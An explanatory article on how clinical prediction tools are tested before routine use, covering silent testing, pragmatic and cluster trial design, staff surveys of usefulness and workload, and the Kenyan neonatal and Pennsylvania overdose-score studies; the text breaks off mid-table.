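# Pragmatic trials of clinical prediction tools: staff-perceived usefulness, workflow and patient outcomes before routine use

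## What prediction tools are and how they are tested before routine use

A clinical prediction tool is software, or a simple scoring rule, that estimates the probability of a health event for an individual patient, such as a heart attack in the next ten years or death on the ward in the next day. Most of these tools now run inside the electronic health record, the computer system staff use to record and order care. A tool that shows staff its estimate while they are deciding on care is a form of clinical decision support, which includes any system that gives staff patient-specific information or advice. Historically, most decision support applied rules written by experts, as Peek, Capurro and colleagues explain in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a review of how such systems enter practice. Newer systems often use a model that software has fitted to the records of past patients. Hospitals use few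 of the many such models that researchers have built.

### From a score to an outcome

Margaret, an invented patient, is 68, has diabetes, and sees her general practitioner (GP) twice a year. A prediction tool uses her age and her blood and urine test results, all taken from her record, to estimate a 6% probability that her kidneys will fail within two years. Her clinic has set a threshold of 2% for referral to a kidney specialist, a figure that *When impact trials are not feasible*, a methods paper on kidney disease, uses as an example. Margaret's risk is above the threshold, so a message appears when the GP opens her record. The GP reads it and refers her. The specialist prescribes a drug that slows the damage, and Margaret avoids dialysis.

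Margaret benefits only at the last step, and any earlier step can fail. The tool may lack data because nobody ordered the urine test. The score may be wrong for patients like her because the model was trained on data from younger people. The threshold may be so high that it misses her, or so low that she is one of hundreds of patients flagged. The message may appear while the GP is renewing a prescription and Margaret is at home. The GP may disagree with it, or may have known about her kidneys for years. If she is referred, the specialist may have a ten-month waiting list, or may find that she already takes the drug. The drug may also not work for her.

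Some patients are missed at each step between prediction and treatment, and these losses multiply. Suppose 100 patients in a region are heading for kidney failure and the tool flags 90 of them. GPs see the message for 72 and act on it for 36, and 25 of those start treatment. If treatment prevents a quarter of kidney failures, about six of the original 100 patients avoid kidney failure, and some of those six would have been referred without the tool. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a better model often makes little difference. Flagging 95 patients instead of 90 would prevent less than one more case, while getting GPs to act on every message they see would double the benefit.

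Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI as an intervention* that prediction tools are interventions on patients, much as drugs are. A tool has to change what staff do, and that change has to improve outcomes.

### Accuracy and benefit

Developers usually report how accurate a tool is. Discrimination is the tool's ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the event than to patients who will not. The C statistic measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. For a yes-or-no event, the C statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers abbreviate to AUC or AUROC. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share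 of patients without the event whom it does not flag. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a patient.

A tool can have high sensitivity and specificity even when most of its messages are false alarms. If 20 patients in 1,000 will have the event, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Staff then receive 116 messages, and about one in six is correct. If the event is rarer, a larger share of the messages are false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

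All three measures compare predictions with events. They cannot measure benefit, because that requires comparing patients whose clinicians had the tool with patients whose clinicians did not. An accurate tool can fail to help, as a blood-clot score for hospitalized children did in the CLOT trial at Vanderbilt. Often the comparison has not been made. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding intolerance in critically ill patients*, a 2026 systematic review, found models with acceptable to excellent discrimination but no study that formally evaluated whether acting on them improved care.

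Even an accurate tool can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from radiotherapy. A medical center wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of treatment, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumor growth, because patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it.

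In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow tumors and half have fast ones, and everyone receives radiotherapy at first. Six-month survival is 70% in the slow group and 40% in the fast group, which gives the model a C statistic of 0.65. Once the center stops treating fast tumors, survival in that group drops to 20% but the C statistic rises to 0.75, so anyone monitoring accuracy alone would record an improvement.

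A tool's C statistic can also fall because the tool helps patients. If it flags high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and the treatment works, many of them no longer have the event. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy of treating everyone or no one. The paper also covers calibration in this setting. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. If a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, it has not changed outcomes and was therefore useless for deciding on treatment.

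### The order of evaluation

Researchers usually test a tool in stages, starting with those in which mistakes cannot harm anyone. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 paper on choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a typical sequence: development on past data, checks on data from other places and later years, silent testing, a small clinical study, a randomized trial, and surveillance once the tool is in routine use. User studies, in which staff try a prototype or answer questions about a planned tool, usually take place before anyone relies on the tool for care.

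Testing a prediction tool on past data takes few resources. The team runs the model on the records of patients whose outcomes are already known, preferably patients whose data were not used to build it. The weakness of this test is that the records have usually been selected and cleaned, and live data are messier.

Silent testing, also called shadow mode, addresses this weakness by running the tool on live patient data while hiding its output from the staff giving care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read kidney ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from poor drainage, and predicted which infants would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had a C statistic of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients, and the C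 statistic was 0.50, no better than chance. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

The team suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different ratio of left to right obstructed kidneys. Adding age and side to the model brought the C statistic to only 0.51. The main problem was the file format, as the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the C statistic to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 or better on 711 further kidneys. Joshi and colleagues comment that comparing the two datasets beforehand could have saved time. That is fair, though teams seldom know in advance which difference will matter.

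Silent testing is also easy to approve because it leaves care unchanged. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 study from the British National Health Service, hid a tool's output from radiologists, and local governance teams could treat the work as a service evaluation. Hiding the output removed any risk that radiologists would rely on it too heavily, but it also made it impossible to test whether they would.

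Researchers have to involve staff in user studies to assess perceived utility and workflow impact. Perceived utility is how useful staff find a tool or expect it to be, and workflow impact is the change it causes in their time, tasks and interruptions. Both matter for adoption, which is whether staff use the tool at all when they have the chance. The five earlier reviews that Peek and colleagues summarize often identified extra workload and disrupted workflow as barriers, and perceived usefulness as a help. Most of this evidence comes from interviews with health professionals, and a favorable opinion of a prototype is a weak guide to how staff will behave when they are busy.

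In early live evaluation, staff see the tool's output and use it in real care for the first time, on a small scale. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, the standard checklist for reporting such studies. The checklist came out of a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries and has 17 items specific to artificial intelligence and 10 generic ones. Under DECIDE-AI, an early study should report whether the tool is clinically useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need.

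The group treats the staff who use a tool as study participants alongside the patients, because a tool's effect can depend on the user's experience and researchers will collect data about users, such as their reasons for departing from a recommendation. It also makes a comparison group optional. Early studies are usually too small to establish efficacy, because results vary with both the patient and the user, so Vasey and colleagues see more value in finding and correcting faults. At this stage, a team may change the tool partway through the study if it does so safely and reports the change. In a large comparative trial, such a change could make the result impossible to interpret. The experts discussed users' trust in the tool at length but left it off the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still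 be badly designed.

After this comes the randomized trial, which compares patients whose care includes the tool with patients whose care does not, and then, if the result is good, routine use. Deployment means this last step, the point at which a tool becomes standard across a site. A trial in which half of a hospital's doctors see a score therefore takes place before deployment, even though real doctors are treating real patients with it. (Many technical papers use the word more loosely, for any live use.)

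### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

Randomized trials can answer two different questions. An explanatory trial asks whether an intervention can work under ideal conditions, and a pragmatic trial asks whether it does work under usual ones. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, treat these as the ends of a continuum. PRECIS-2 is a planning aid that breaks a trial's design into nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). For a trial of a prediction tool, the domains and the pragmatic end of each look roughly like this:

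| Domain | What it asks | A pragmatic choice for a prediction tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who is in the trial? | Every patient whom the tool would score in routine use |
| Recruitment | How do they get into it? | Through ordinary visits and admissions |
| Setting | Where does it take place? | The kinds of clinic or ward that would later use the tool |
| Organisation | What staff and resources does it need? | Existing staff, with no more training than a normal launch |
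| Flexibility (delivery) | How strictly must staff follow a protocol? | Staff may follow or ignore the message |
| Flexibility (adherence) | What makes participants comply? | Nothing beyond usual encouragement |
| Follow-up | How closely does the trial track patients? | Through data already in the record |
| Primary outcome | Does it matter to participants? | An event that patients care about |
| Primary analysis | Does it include all the data? | Everyone, by assigned group |

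The last row describes intention-to-treat analysis, which compares patients by the group they were assigned to, whether or not anyone used the tool for them. If GPs ignore half the messages, the patients those messages were about still count in the tool group. A clinic deciding whether to buy the tool needs the result of this analysis, because its own GPs will ignore some messages too.

Trials of prediction tools probably depart from routine care most easily in the organisation domain. Suppose a research nurse telephones the doctor whenever a score is high. The trial may succeed because of the nurse, and the benefit may vanish when the grant ends. Loudon and colleagues make an exception for resources that the intervention cannot work without, which the protocol should describe as part of the intervention. If the nurse is one of these, a hospital that adopts the tool would have to pay for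 the nurse as well.

The scores are not very reliable. *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health (NIH)* analysed five American pragmatic trials and found that raters struggled with the system. The statistic for agreement between them ranged from 0.05 to 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. PRECIS-2 is more useful for helping people debate a trial's design while they plan it than for measuring the finished design.

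When a pragmatic trial, run under ordinary conditions, finds no benefit, the result alone does not show whether the tool's message failed to affect staff decisions or the treatment did not work. Investigators can distinguish between the two only if they also recorded how often staff saw the message and what they did next.

### Randomizing patients, clusters and steps

The simplest design randomizes patients. Margaret's GP gets a message about her but none about Tom, who has the same test results and is in the control group. The same GP treats both, and after a dozen messages starts to notice weak kidneys without help and refers Tom too. Trialists call this contamination. It improves care in the control group, which shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the tool look less effective than it is. Contamination is more serious when the tool is a simple reminder, which a GP can easily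 memorize. A GP cannot compute a forty-variable score for Tom, but messages about other patients can still make the GP more alert to kidney disease in him.

A cluster-randomized trial avoids most of this by assigning whole groups, or clusters, such as clinics, wards or clinicians, to have the tool or not. Staff who share work have to be in the same cluster. In the *Subthreshold opioid use disorder prevention (STOP) trial*, which tests a care program rather than a prediction tool, each cluster is an individual primary care clinician, except at one site where clinicians look after patients as a team and the whole team is one cluster.

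In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the tool, in random order. For example, twelve clinics might start without it, with three switching it on every three months until all twelve have it. Managers who already believe in a tool often prefer this design because every clinic eventually gets it and the technical team can install it in batches. However, most of the data without the tool come from early months and most of the data with it from later ones, so the effects of a bad winter or a new drug can be mistaken for effects of the tool. The analysis has to adjust for time, and the result depends on how well it does so.

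*Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomized trials of decision support in health records, most of which tested reminders to follow a guideline. It classed 55 as randomized by cluster, 27 by clinician and 24 by patient. The 27 trials randomized by clinician are in effect cluster trials too, because all of a clinician's patients go into the same group.

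Clusters cost statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Patients of the same clinician resemble one another: they live in the same area, and one person's habits shape their care. A second patient from the same clinician therefore adds less information than a patient from somewhere else. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between clusters, so it is 0 if patients within a cluster are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With m patients in each cluster, a trial needs more patients than an individually randomized one by a factor called the design effect:

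design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 90 patients per clinician and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so even this small correlation raises the required sample from 1,000 patients to 1,890. The increase is smaller when there are fewer patients per clinician. *Improvement of participation rate in colorectal cancer (CRC) screening*, the protocol of a trial that trains GPs in how to talk about screening, assumes the same ρ with only 10 patients per GP, which gives a design effect of 1.09 and raises the required sample from 752 patients to 820. The same protocol gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for ρ. At 90 patients per clinician, the design effect would range from 1.09 to 5.45, so a wrong guess about ρ can leave a trial with far too few patients.

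Recruiting more clinicians works much better than adding patients to existing clusters. At ρ = 0.01, 90 patients from one clinician provide as much information as about 48 unrelated patients. Doubling them to 180 raises that to only about 65, and it cannot exceed 100 (1/ρ) however many patients are added. The formula assumes equal cluster sizes and a simple comparison of two groups. Stepped-wedge trials need a more complex version.

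### Levels of outcome

A trial can measure success at several points along the chain that began with Margaret's test results. It can check whether the tool's score was accurate and arrived in time. Among staff, it can measure adoption, workload, perceived utility and acceptance (the share of the tool's recommendations that staff carry out). Process-of-care measures cover what was done for patients, such as referrals, tests and prescriptions. Patient outcomes include the events the tool is meant to prevent, kidney failure in Margaret's case, and any harm from extra treatment. Costs include the tool itself, staff time and the care that follows. Researchers often leave cost to separate studies. DECIDE-AI, for example, dropped the two economic items from its draft checklist, and many of the experts involved commented that economics was a different kind of evaluation.

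The sample sizes required push trials toward the middle of this list. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in referrals from 30% to 40%, an individually randomized trial needs about 350 patients in each group. To detect a fall in kidney failure from 2% to 1.5%, it needs about 10,800. With the design effect of 1.89, these numbers rise to roughly 670 and 20,400. Consistent with this, 60 of the 106 trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed had only a process measure as their primary outcome. Sixty-five trials reported a positive primary outcome, but many of these outcomes were changes in what clinicians ordered, which don't show whether patients' health changed. Trials paid even less attention to the burden on staff. Of the 96 that used alerts, 14 looked at alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians to stop reading messages when too many arrive.

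## A newborn risk score in Kenya: asking staff about usefulness and workload before launch

From August to November 2025, nurses and midwives at three Kenyan health facilities filled in an extra paper form for 400 newborns, once on the day of delivery and again the next day. The form listed 21 candidate predictors of newborn death, covering the mother, the pregnancy, the delivery, the baby's condition and the first observations after birth. In December the research team asked ten of the staff what they thought of the form, and Nyatuka, Macharia and colleagues (2026) report the answers in *Usability and Workflow Integration of a Machine Learning–Derived Neonatal Risk Predictor*.

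The predictors came from a machine-learning model with a C statistic above 0.80, but the staff probably never saw a risk score. In the study protocol, *Kenyan Neonatal Mortality Risk Predictor* (Nyatuka, Macharia and colleagues, 2026), the team planned not to enter the data into the model, and the results paper describes no scores. The pilot therefore tested whether staff could collect the model's inputs during ordinary work. This is a sensible first test because the model cannot run without those inputs. But a nurse who called the tool useful was judging either a checklist or the finished product as they imagined it.

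The facilities were a public hospital in Matuu, a mission hospital in Nazareth and a health center in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi. Together they had 43 neonatal staff. The ten respondents were eight nurses and two midwives. Four worked in Kibera, four in Matuu and two in Nazareth. Researchers interviewed them face to face, in private, for 20 to 30 minutes.

| What respondents reported | Number |
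|---|---|
| The tool supports early identification of high-risk newborns | 8 of 10 |
| It may improve priorities for care in the first 48 hours | 8 of 10 |
| It was easy to learn after first use | 8 of 10 |
| Their comfort with it grew over the four months | 7 of 10 |
| It was manageable with normal staffing | 6 of 10 |
| High patient volumes raised the documentation burden | 4 of 10 |
| It might duplicate existing forms | 3 of 10 |

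The team also interviewed one leader at each site, and all three named staff shortages as a cause of the burden. *Governance pathways for scaling neonatal risk stratification tools in LMIC health systems* (Nyatuka, Siva and Jabin, 2026; LMIC means low- and middle-income country) reports that one of the leaders said a nurse should ideally care for two patients but might have up to ten. The leaders also doubted that anyone would pay for printing, training and supervision once the research team left.

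### What ten answers can show

Eight out of ten is 80%, but another ten nurses might have answered differently. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 10 and z is 1.96, which gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. So the share of staff who find the tool useful could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The simpler textbook formula gives 55% to 105%, with an impossible upper limit. For the four who reported a heavier burden, the interval is 17% to 69%, so the burden may well have affected most staff.

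These intervals assume that the ten were a random sample, which they were not. The team invited everyone eligible who had worked with the form, and ten were available. Across the whole workforce of 43, the share who agreed that the tool helps could have been anywhere from 19% (8 of 43), if the other 33 all disagreed, to 95% (41 of 43), if they all agreed. The protocol includes a standard formula that gives a sample size of 41, but also a plan to recruit ten.

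However, ten people are enough to find faults. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen users encounters it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Three of the ten raised duplicate paperwork, and a designer can act on that without knowing whether the true share is 10% or 60%. The sample is much too small to compare the sites, with only two respondents from Nazareth.

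### Scoring usability

Part of the Kenyan questionnaire came from the System Usability Scale (SUS), a set of ten statements that a user rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones unfavorable. To score a form, subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. Here is a completed form from Grace, an invented nurse, with the statements shortened:

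| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need help to use it | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Its parts fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is awkward to use | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I feel confident using it | 4 | 3 |
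| 10. I had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |

Grace's points add up to 27, which is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 67.5. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages, and usability specialists often treat 68 as average. The alternating wording keeps people who agree with everything from getting a high score, so someone who answers 4 to all ten statements gets 50.

The System Usability Scale (SUS) has no questions about whether a prediction is right, whether it tells staff anything new or whether they have time for it. A tool that is pleasant to use could therefore score 90 out of 100 even if it had no clinical value. The Kenyan team used a shortened, adapted version and reported answers to single statements, so readers can't compare the results with published SUS scores. Eight people responded to the statement about using the tool frequently, and six of them said they would. Two others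 left it blank.

The team also used the Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire, which is scored from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The median score was a favorable 2.3. The answers about early identification and priorities for care came from a questionnaire that the team wrote for this study. With ten respondents, the team could not check whether those questions measure usefulness reliably.

### Measuring workload

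NASA developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) for aviation, and it is probably the most widely used workload questionnaire in medicine. After a task, the person rates six dimensions from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, the person also compares the dimensions in 15 pairs and picks the one that mattered more in each, so a dimension picked five times gets a weight of 5/15. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average, so ratings of 70, 20, 80, 60, 40 and 30 give a workload score of 50. A high number on the original performance scale means poor performance, so researchers who reverse that scale need to convert the ratings back before averaging.

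*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OrthoPilot, a large-language-model system that gathers orthopedic patients' records and drafts recommendations from admission to rehabilitation. The study randomized 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai between September 2025 and April 2026. Half received usual care. For the other half, physicians saw OrthoPilot's advice before making their final decisions. Forty-two physicians rated their workload under both conditions using the NASA-TLX.

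Mental demand fell from 65 to 49, effort from 67 to 49 and frustration from 53 to 39. Time pressure fell less, from 63 to 58, and physical demand did not change. Physicians rated their own performance better with the system, at 66 compared with 59 without it.

Because each physician rated both conditions, a few harsh or generous raters could not have caused the difference. But the study randomized patients, and the physicians knew when they had the system, so they may have reported less effort simply because they expected it to help. Other measures make the result more believable. With OrthoPilot, fewer admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries took more than nine minutes, although order entry took as long as before. Seventy-five nurses also reported less documentation, and their average questionnaire score for daily documentation time fell from 3.93 to 2.95, though this score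 doesn't measure how many minutes they saved.

Stays became shorter, and the number of patients treated per bed over the eight months rose from 11.90 to 13.06. This is good for the hospital, but it gives the same wards more admissions and discharges to handle. Staff can rate each task as lighter on the NASA-TLX even as the number of tasks grows. The ratings also depend on memory, and they don't separate the effect of a tool from that of a bad shift unless staff give them both with and without the tool. In *Implementation of a surgical ward innovation*, Schonck, Luyer and colleagues (2025) plan to reduce the reliance on memory on a Dutch ward that is introducing wearable monitors. About 70 nurses will rate their workload repeatedly during the study, using a nine-step scale.

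In time-and-motion observation, an observer follows a nurse through a shift and records when each task starts and stops, so the timings don't rely on memory. Nobody did this in Kenya, although Nyatuka and colleagues recommend it for the next study and warn that even 30 extra seconds per baby can be too much on a busy shift. If the form took five minutes at delivery, staff at Matuu, which recorded 200 babies in four months, would spend an average of about eight minutes a day on it. Staff on a shift with four births would spend 20 minutes, so the average would hide the busy shifts that the four respondents complained about.

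Observation is expensive, so it usually covers few shifts. It also cannot record mental effort, and staff may work differently when someone is watching them (the Hawthorne effect).

Record-system logs can track how staff use a tool without an observer. An electronic health record stores the time at which each user opens a page, dismisses a message or places an order. From these entries, researchers can calculate adoption, acceptance of recommendations and time on screen for every member of staff, including those who would never answer a survey. Logs cannot show whether a clinician read an open page or was called away from it, or whether a clinician dismissed a message because they disagreed with it or because they had already acted. They also leave out conversations, telephone calls and anything on paper.

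The completed forms were the closest thing the Kenyan pilot had to a usage log. Staff completed 400, the number set in the protocol, split between the sites as planned. Dividing 400 by all births in the period would give a rough measure of adoption, but Nyatuka and colleagues do not report the number of births, so it is unclear how many babies staff skipped.

### Acceptance and trust

Questions about whether staff would use a tool often come from the technology acceptance model. In this model, people who find a technology useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, which leads to use. A typical questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree that a tool would improve their work, that it would be easy to learn and that they intend to use it. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT) keeps similar ideas and adds social influence (what colleagues and managers expect)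 and facilitating conditions (such as training and equipment). In the Kenyan interviews, two of the three leaders said that visible support from administrators affected staff's motivation to use the form. Unlike the SUS, UTAUT covers both this support and the staff shortages.

Both models describe how an opinion might lead to action, but a survey records only the opinion. It also records the supposed cause and effect from the same person within a few minutes. People who happen to feel positive about technology may rate usefulness, ease and intention highly, which would make the three answers correlate even if none of them affects behavior.

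In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) used items based on both models to survey 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta from February to April 2025. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust advice from artificial intelligence (AI), compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Of six conditions for adopting such a tool, respondents rated avoiding disruption to their workflow as the most important.

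Eleven clinicians also gave interviews, and five of them worked through a hypothetical case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In contrast to the survey results, these five were skeptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn a survey of 57. But asking clinicians whether they would trust AI with a critically ill patient is different from asking whether they would want advice on a particular drug, and a developer who asked only one of these questions could reach the wrong conclusion about where to start.

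The interviewees also chose between pairs of mock alerts. Ten of 11 preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommendation, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so Darla and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. They also note that they measured perceived acceptability, not use or patient outcomes.

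### Would the tool change a decision?

A near-live test comes closer to measuring how clinicians would use a tool. Clinicians work through real past cases, first without the tool and then with it, while researchers record whether their decisions change. *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital that remotely monitors more than 4,000 patients with implanted heart devices. The tool used data from implanted defibrillators, which can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. It estimated the risk of such a rhythm in the next 30 days and listed the measurements that raised or lowered the estimate.

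Seven heart-rhythm specialists each reviewed five cases, for a total of 35 walkthroughs. They agreed that the tool supported their decision in 23 of them and that it could help them decide faster in 18. It changed their decision in one. Several said that it confirmed what they already thought, and one asked whether it was "nice to have" rather than a "need to have." If the specialists had been asked only about support, the result would have been 66% approval, without the more important finding that the tool changed only one decision.

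The choice of cases probably made the tool look less useful in some ways and more useful in others. The specialists intended to contact the patient in all 35 walkthroughs, so the tool could do little to change that decision. Two of the five patients had atrial fibrillation, a rhythm problem that the tool was not built to predict. But its output was correct in all five cases, so the specialists never had to deal with a false alarm. In testing on past data, about a third of its alarms had been false.

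The same team of specialists had stopped using an earlier tool, OptiVol, which warned of fluid building up in patients with heart failure, because it raised too many false alarms and created extra work. One of them said "you only really discover" this by working with such a tool. Another predicted that they would check the new tool's output for two months and rely on it alone from the third, but the study could not test this.

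### Does a favorable answer predict use?

None of these studies followed the same staff from a survey before launch to their use of the tool afterward. Only the OptiVol example shows what staff did later, and Matthiesen and colleagues did not record what the team had thought of it beforehand. Staff hopes for PRISM, an emergency-admission score in Welsh general practice, and the favorable staff survey on AI Consult, a language-model tool in Kenyan primary care, come from trials that measured much more than opinion. These studies offer almost no evidence for the plausible assumption that approval leads to use, and there are good reasons to expect approval to be too high.

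One possible source of error is courtesy bias, the tendency to give an answer that will please the person asking. In Kenya the questioners came from the team that had introduced the form, and the protocol made one staff member at each site a co-investigator who would give the form to colleagues. The protocol also stated that the team expected a positive user experience. If only half the staff found the form useful, and six in ten of the others said it was useful out of politeness, the survey would show 80% approval. A confidence interval does not account for this bias, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the figure.

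A Japanese study shows how uniform such answers can be. Ikegami, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the utility and challenges for implementation of a risk prediction system*, had 49 hospital pharmacists try a paper score for the risk that denosumab, a bone drug, would lower a patient's calcium too far. Six questions asked how far they agreed that the score was clear, quick, simple or useful. None of the 294 answers was "disagree" or "strongly disagree." No pharmacist agreed that using the score had caused confusion, yet one commented that they had almost entered the wrong calcium value. The pharmacists worked at hospitals that had helped to develop or evaluate the score, which Ikegami and colleagues acknowledge may have made the answers more positive. The questionnaire was anonymous, but the ratings cannot show whether pharmacists still held back criticism or the score was simply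 good.

Relying on volunteers can also bias a survey. The Emory team recruited through email lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, and could not calculate a response rate. Suppose 1,000 clinicians saw the invitation and half of them trusted AI. If 9% of those who trusted it replied and 3% of the others did, the survey would have 60 respondents, 75% of whom trusted AI. It would overstate trust even if every respondent answered honestly. It could instead understate trust if people with a grievance were more likely to reply.

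Hypothetical questions add to the error because people imagine a tool that works and a day when they have time to use it. Ikegami's pharmacists tried the score outside their normal work, and 40 of the 49 still expected at least a slight burden from using it routinely. The Kenyan study is stronger on this point because its respondents had used the form with real babies for four months. But the form gave them no prediction, so any question about how they would respond to a high score is still hypothetical. A nurse with nine other patients may be unable to do anything more for a baby the tool flags.

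Early answers can also be too negative. Seven of the ten Kenyan respondents said they grew more comfortable with the form over the four months, so a survey in the first week might have drawn less favourable answers. Staff will also use a tool they dislike if managers make it compulsory.

Asking staff is still worthwhile, mainly because a survey is inexpensive and complaints are more informative than praise. People tend to approve out of courtesy, so four nurses who tell a researcher in person that the form adds to their burden on busy days deserve more weight than eight who say it is useful. The leaders' accounts of short staffing and parallel records support the nurses' complaints. A hospital can work on these problems before it installs anything, by merging the form with the delivery register or deciding who fills it in when the ward is full. Nyatuka and colleagues suggest both. Waiting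 to find such faults in a randomized trial would waste a great deal of money and effort.

More specific questions would also help, because staff may answer "Is this tool useful?" with a polite yes. Interviewers could ask "What did you do differently for the last baby with a worrying form?", which is harder to answer out of politeness, and "Which existing form would you drop to make time for this one?", which makes the added workload explicit. The interviewers should come from outside the project. If the tool later runs in an electronic record, researchers could, with consent, link each person's answers to their logged use six months later and check whether the staff who approved of the tool were the ones who used it.

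## An overdose-risk score in Pennsylvania: silent testing and a trial built into the record system

A research team at UPMC, a health system with 181 primary care practices in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland, tested a score that estimates a patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The team first ran the score for four months without showing it to staff. After this silent test and a small live one, they began a randomized trial called mPROVEN, which Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. The team enrolled the 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expects results by mid-2027.

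### What clinicians see

The model uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs are demographics, diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, all from the electronic health record. Every week it scores adults who had an opioid prescription in the past year, except those with cancer or in hospice care. Patients count as being at elevated risk if they score at or above the 92.5th percentile of the group used to train the model.

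The trial randomizes whole practices to three arms. In the first, care continues as usual. In the second, clinicians see a non-interrupting flag at the side of an elevated-risk patient's record and can hover over it for details. In the third, clinicians see the flag and also get prompts while placing orders.

One prompt concerns naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It appears when a clinician enters any prescription for a flagged patient with no naloxone order in the past year. Prescribing naloxone is the preselected choice, but the clinician can instead decline to order it, record that the patient refused it, dismiss the prompt or defer the prompt for 24 hours.

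The other prompts are requests for a short written reason. They appear when a clinician starts an opioid in a patient who had none in the past year, orders more than 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day (a scale for comparing opioid doses), or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that raises the risk of overdose. Writing a reason turns off that prompt for three months. If the clinician dismisses the prompt instead, it returns at the next eligible visit.

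### What the trial counts as success

Overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size to detect a change in them, so the primary outcome is a score from 0 to 3 for safer prescribing, measured four months after a patient's first visit in the trial. Patients get one point for a naloxone order or fill in the past year, one for an average opioid dose below 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day, and one for no recent overlap of opioids and benzodiazepines. Those with no opioid prescription automatically get the last two points.

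Robert, an invented patient, takes a high opioid dose and a benzodiazepine and has no naloxone, so he scores 0. If his doctor accepts the naloxone prompt, he scores 1, even if he never collects the drug. He would score 3 if the doctor also stopped his opioids overnight, even though stopping so suddenly could harm him.

To choose the sample size, the team assumed these results:

| At four months | Usual care | Flag only | Flag and prompts |
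|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone order or fill | 12% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| No high opioid dose | 90% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| No benzodiazepine overlap | 94% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| All three points | 10.1% | 14.7% | 18.1% |

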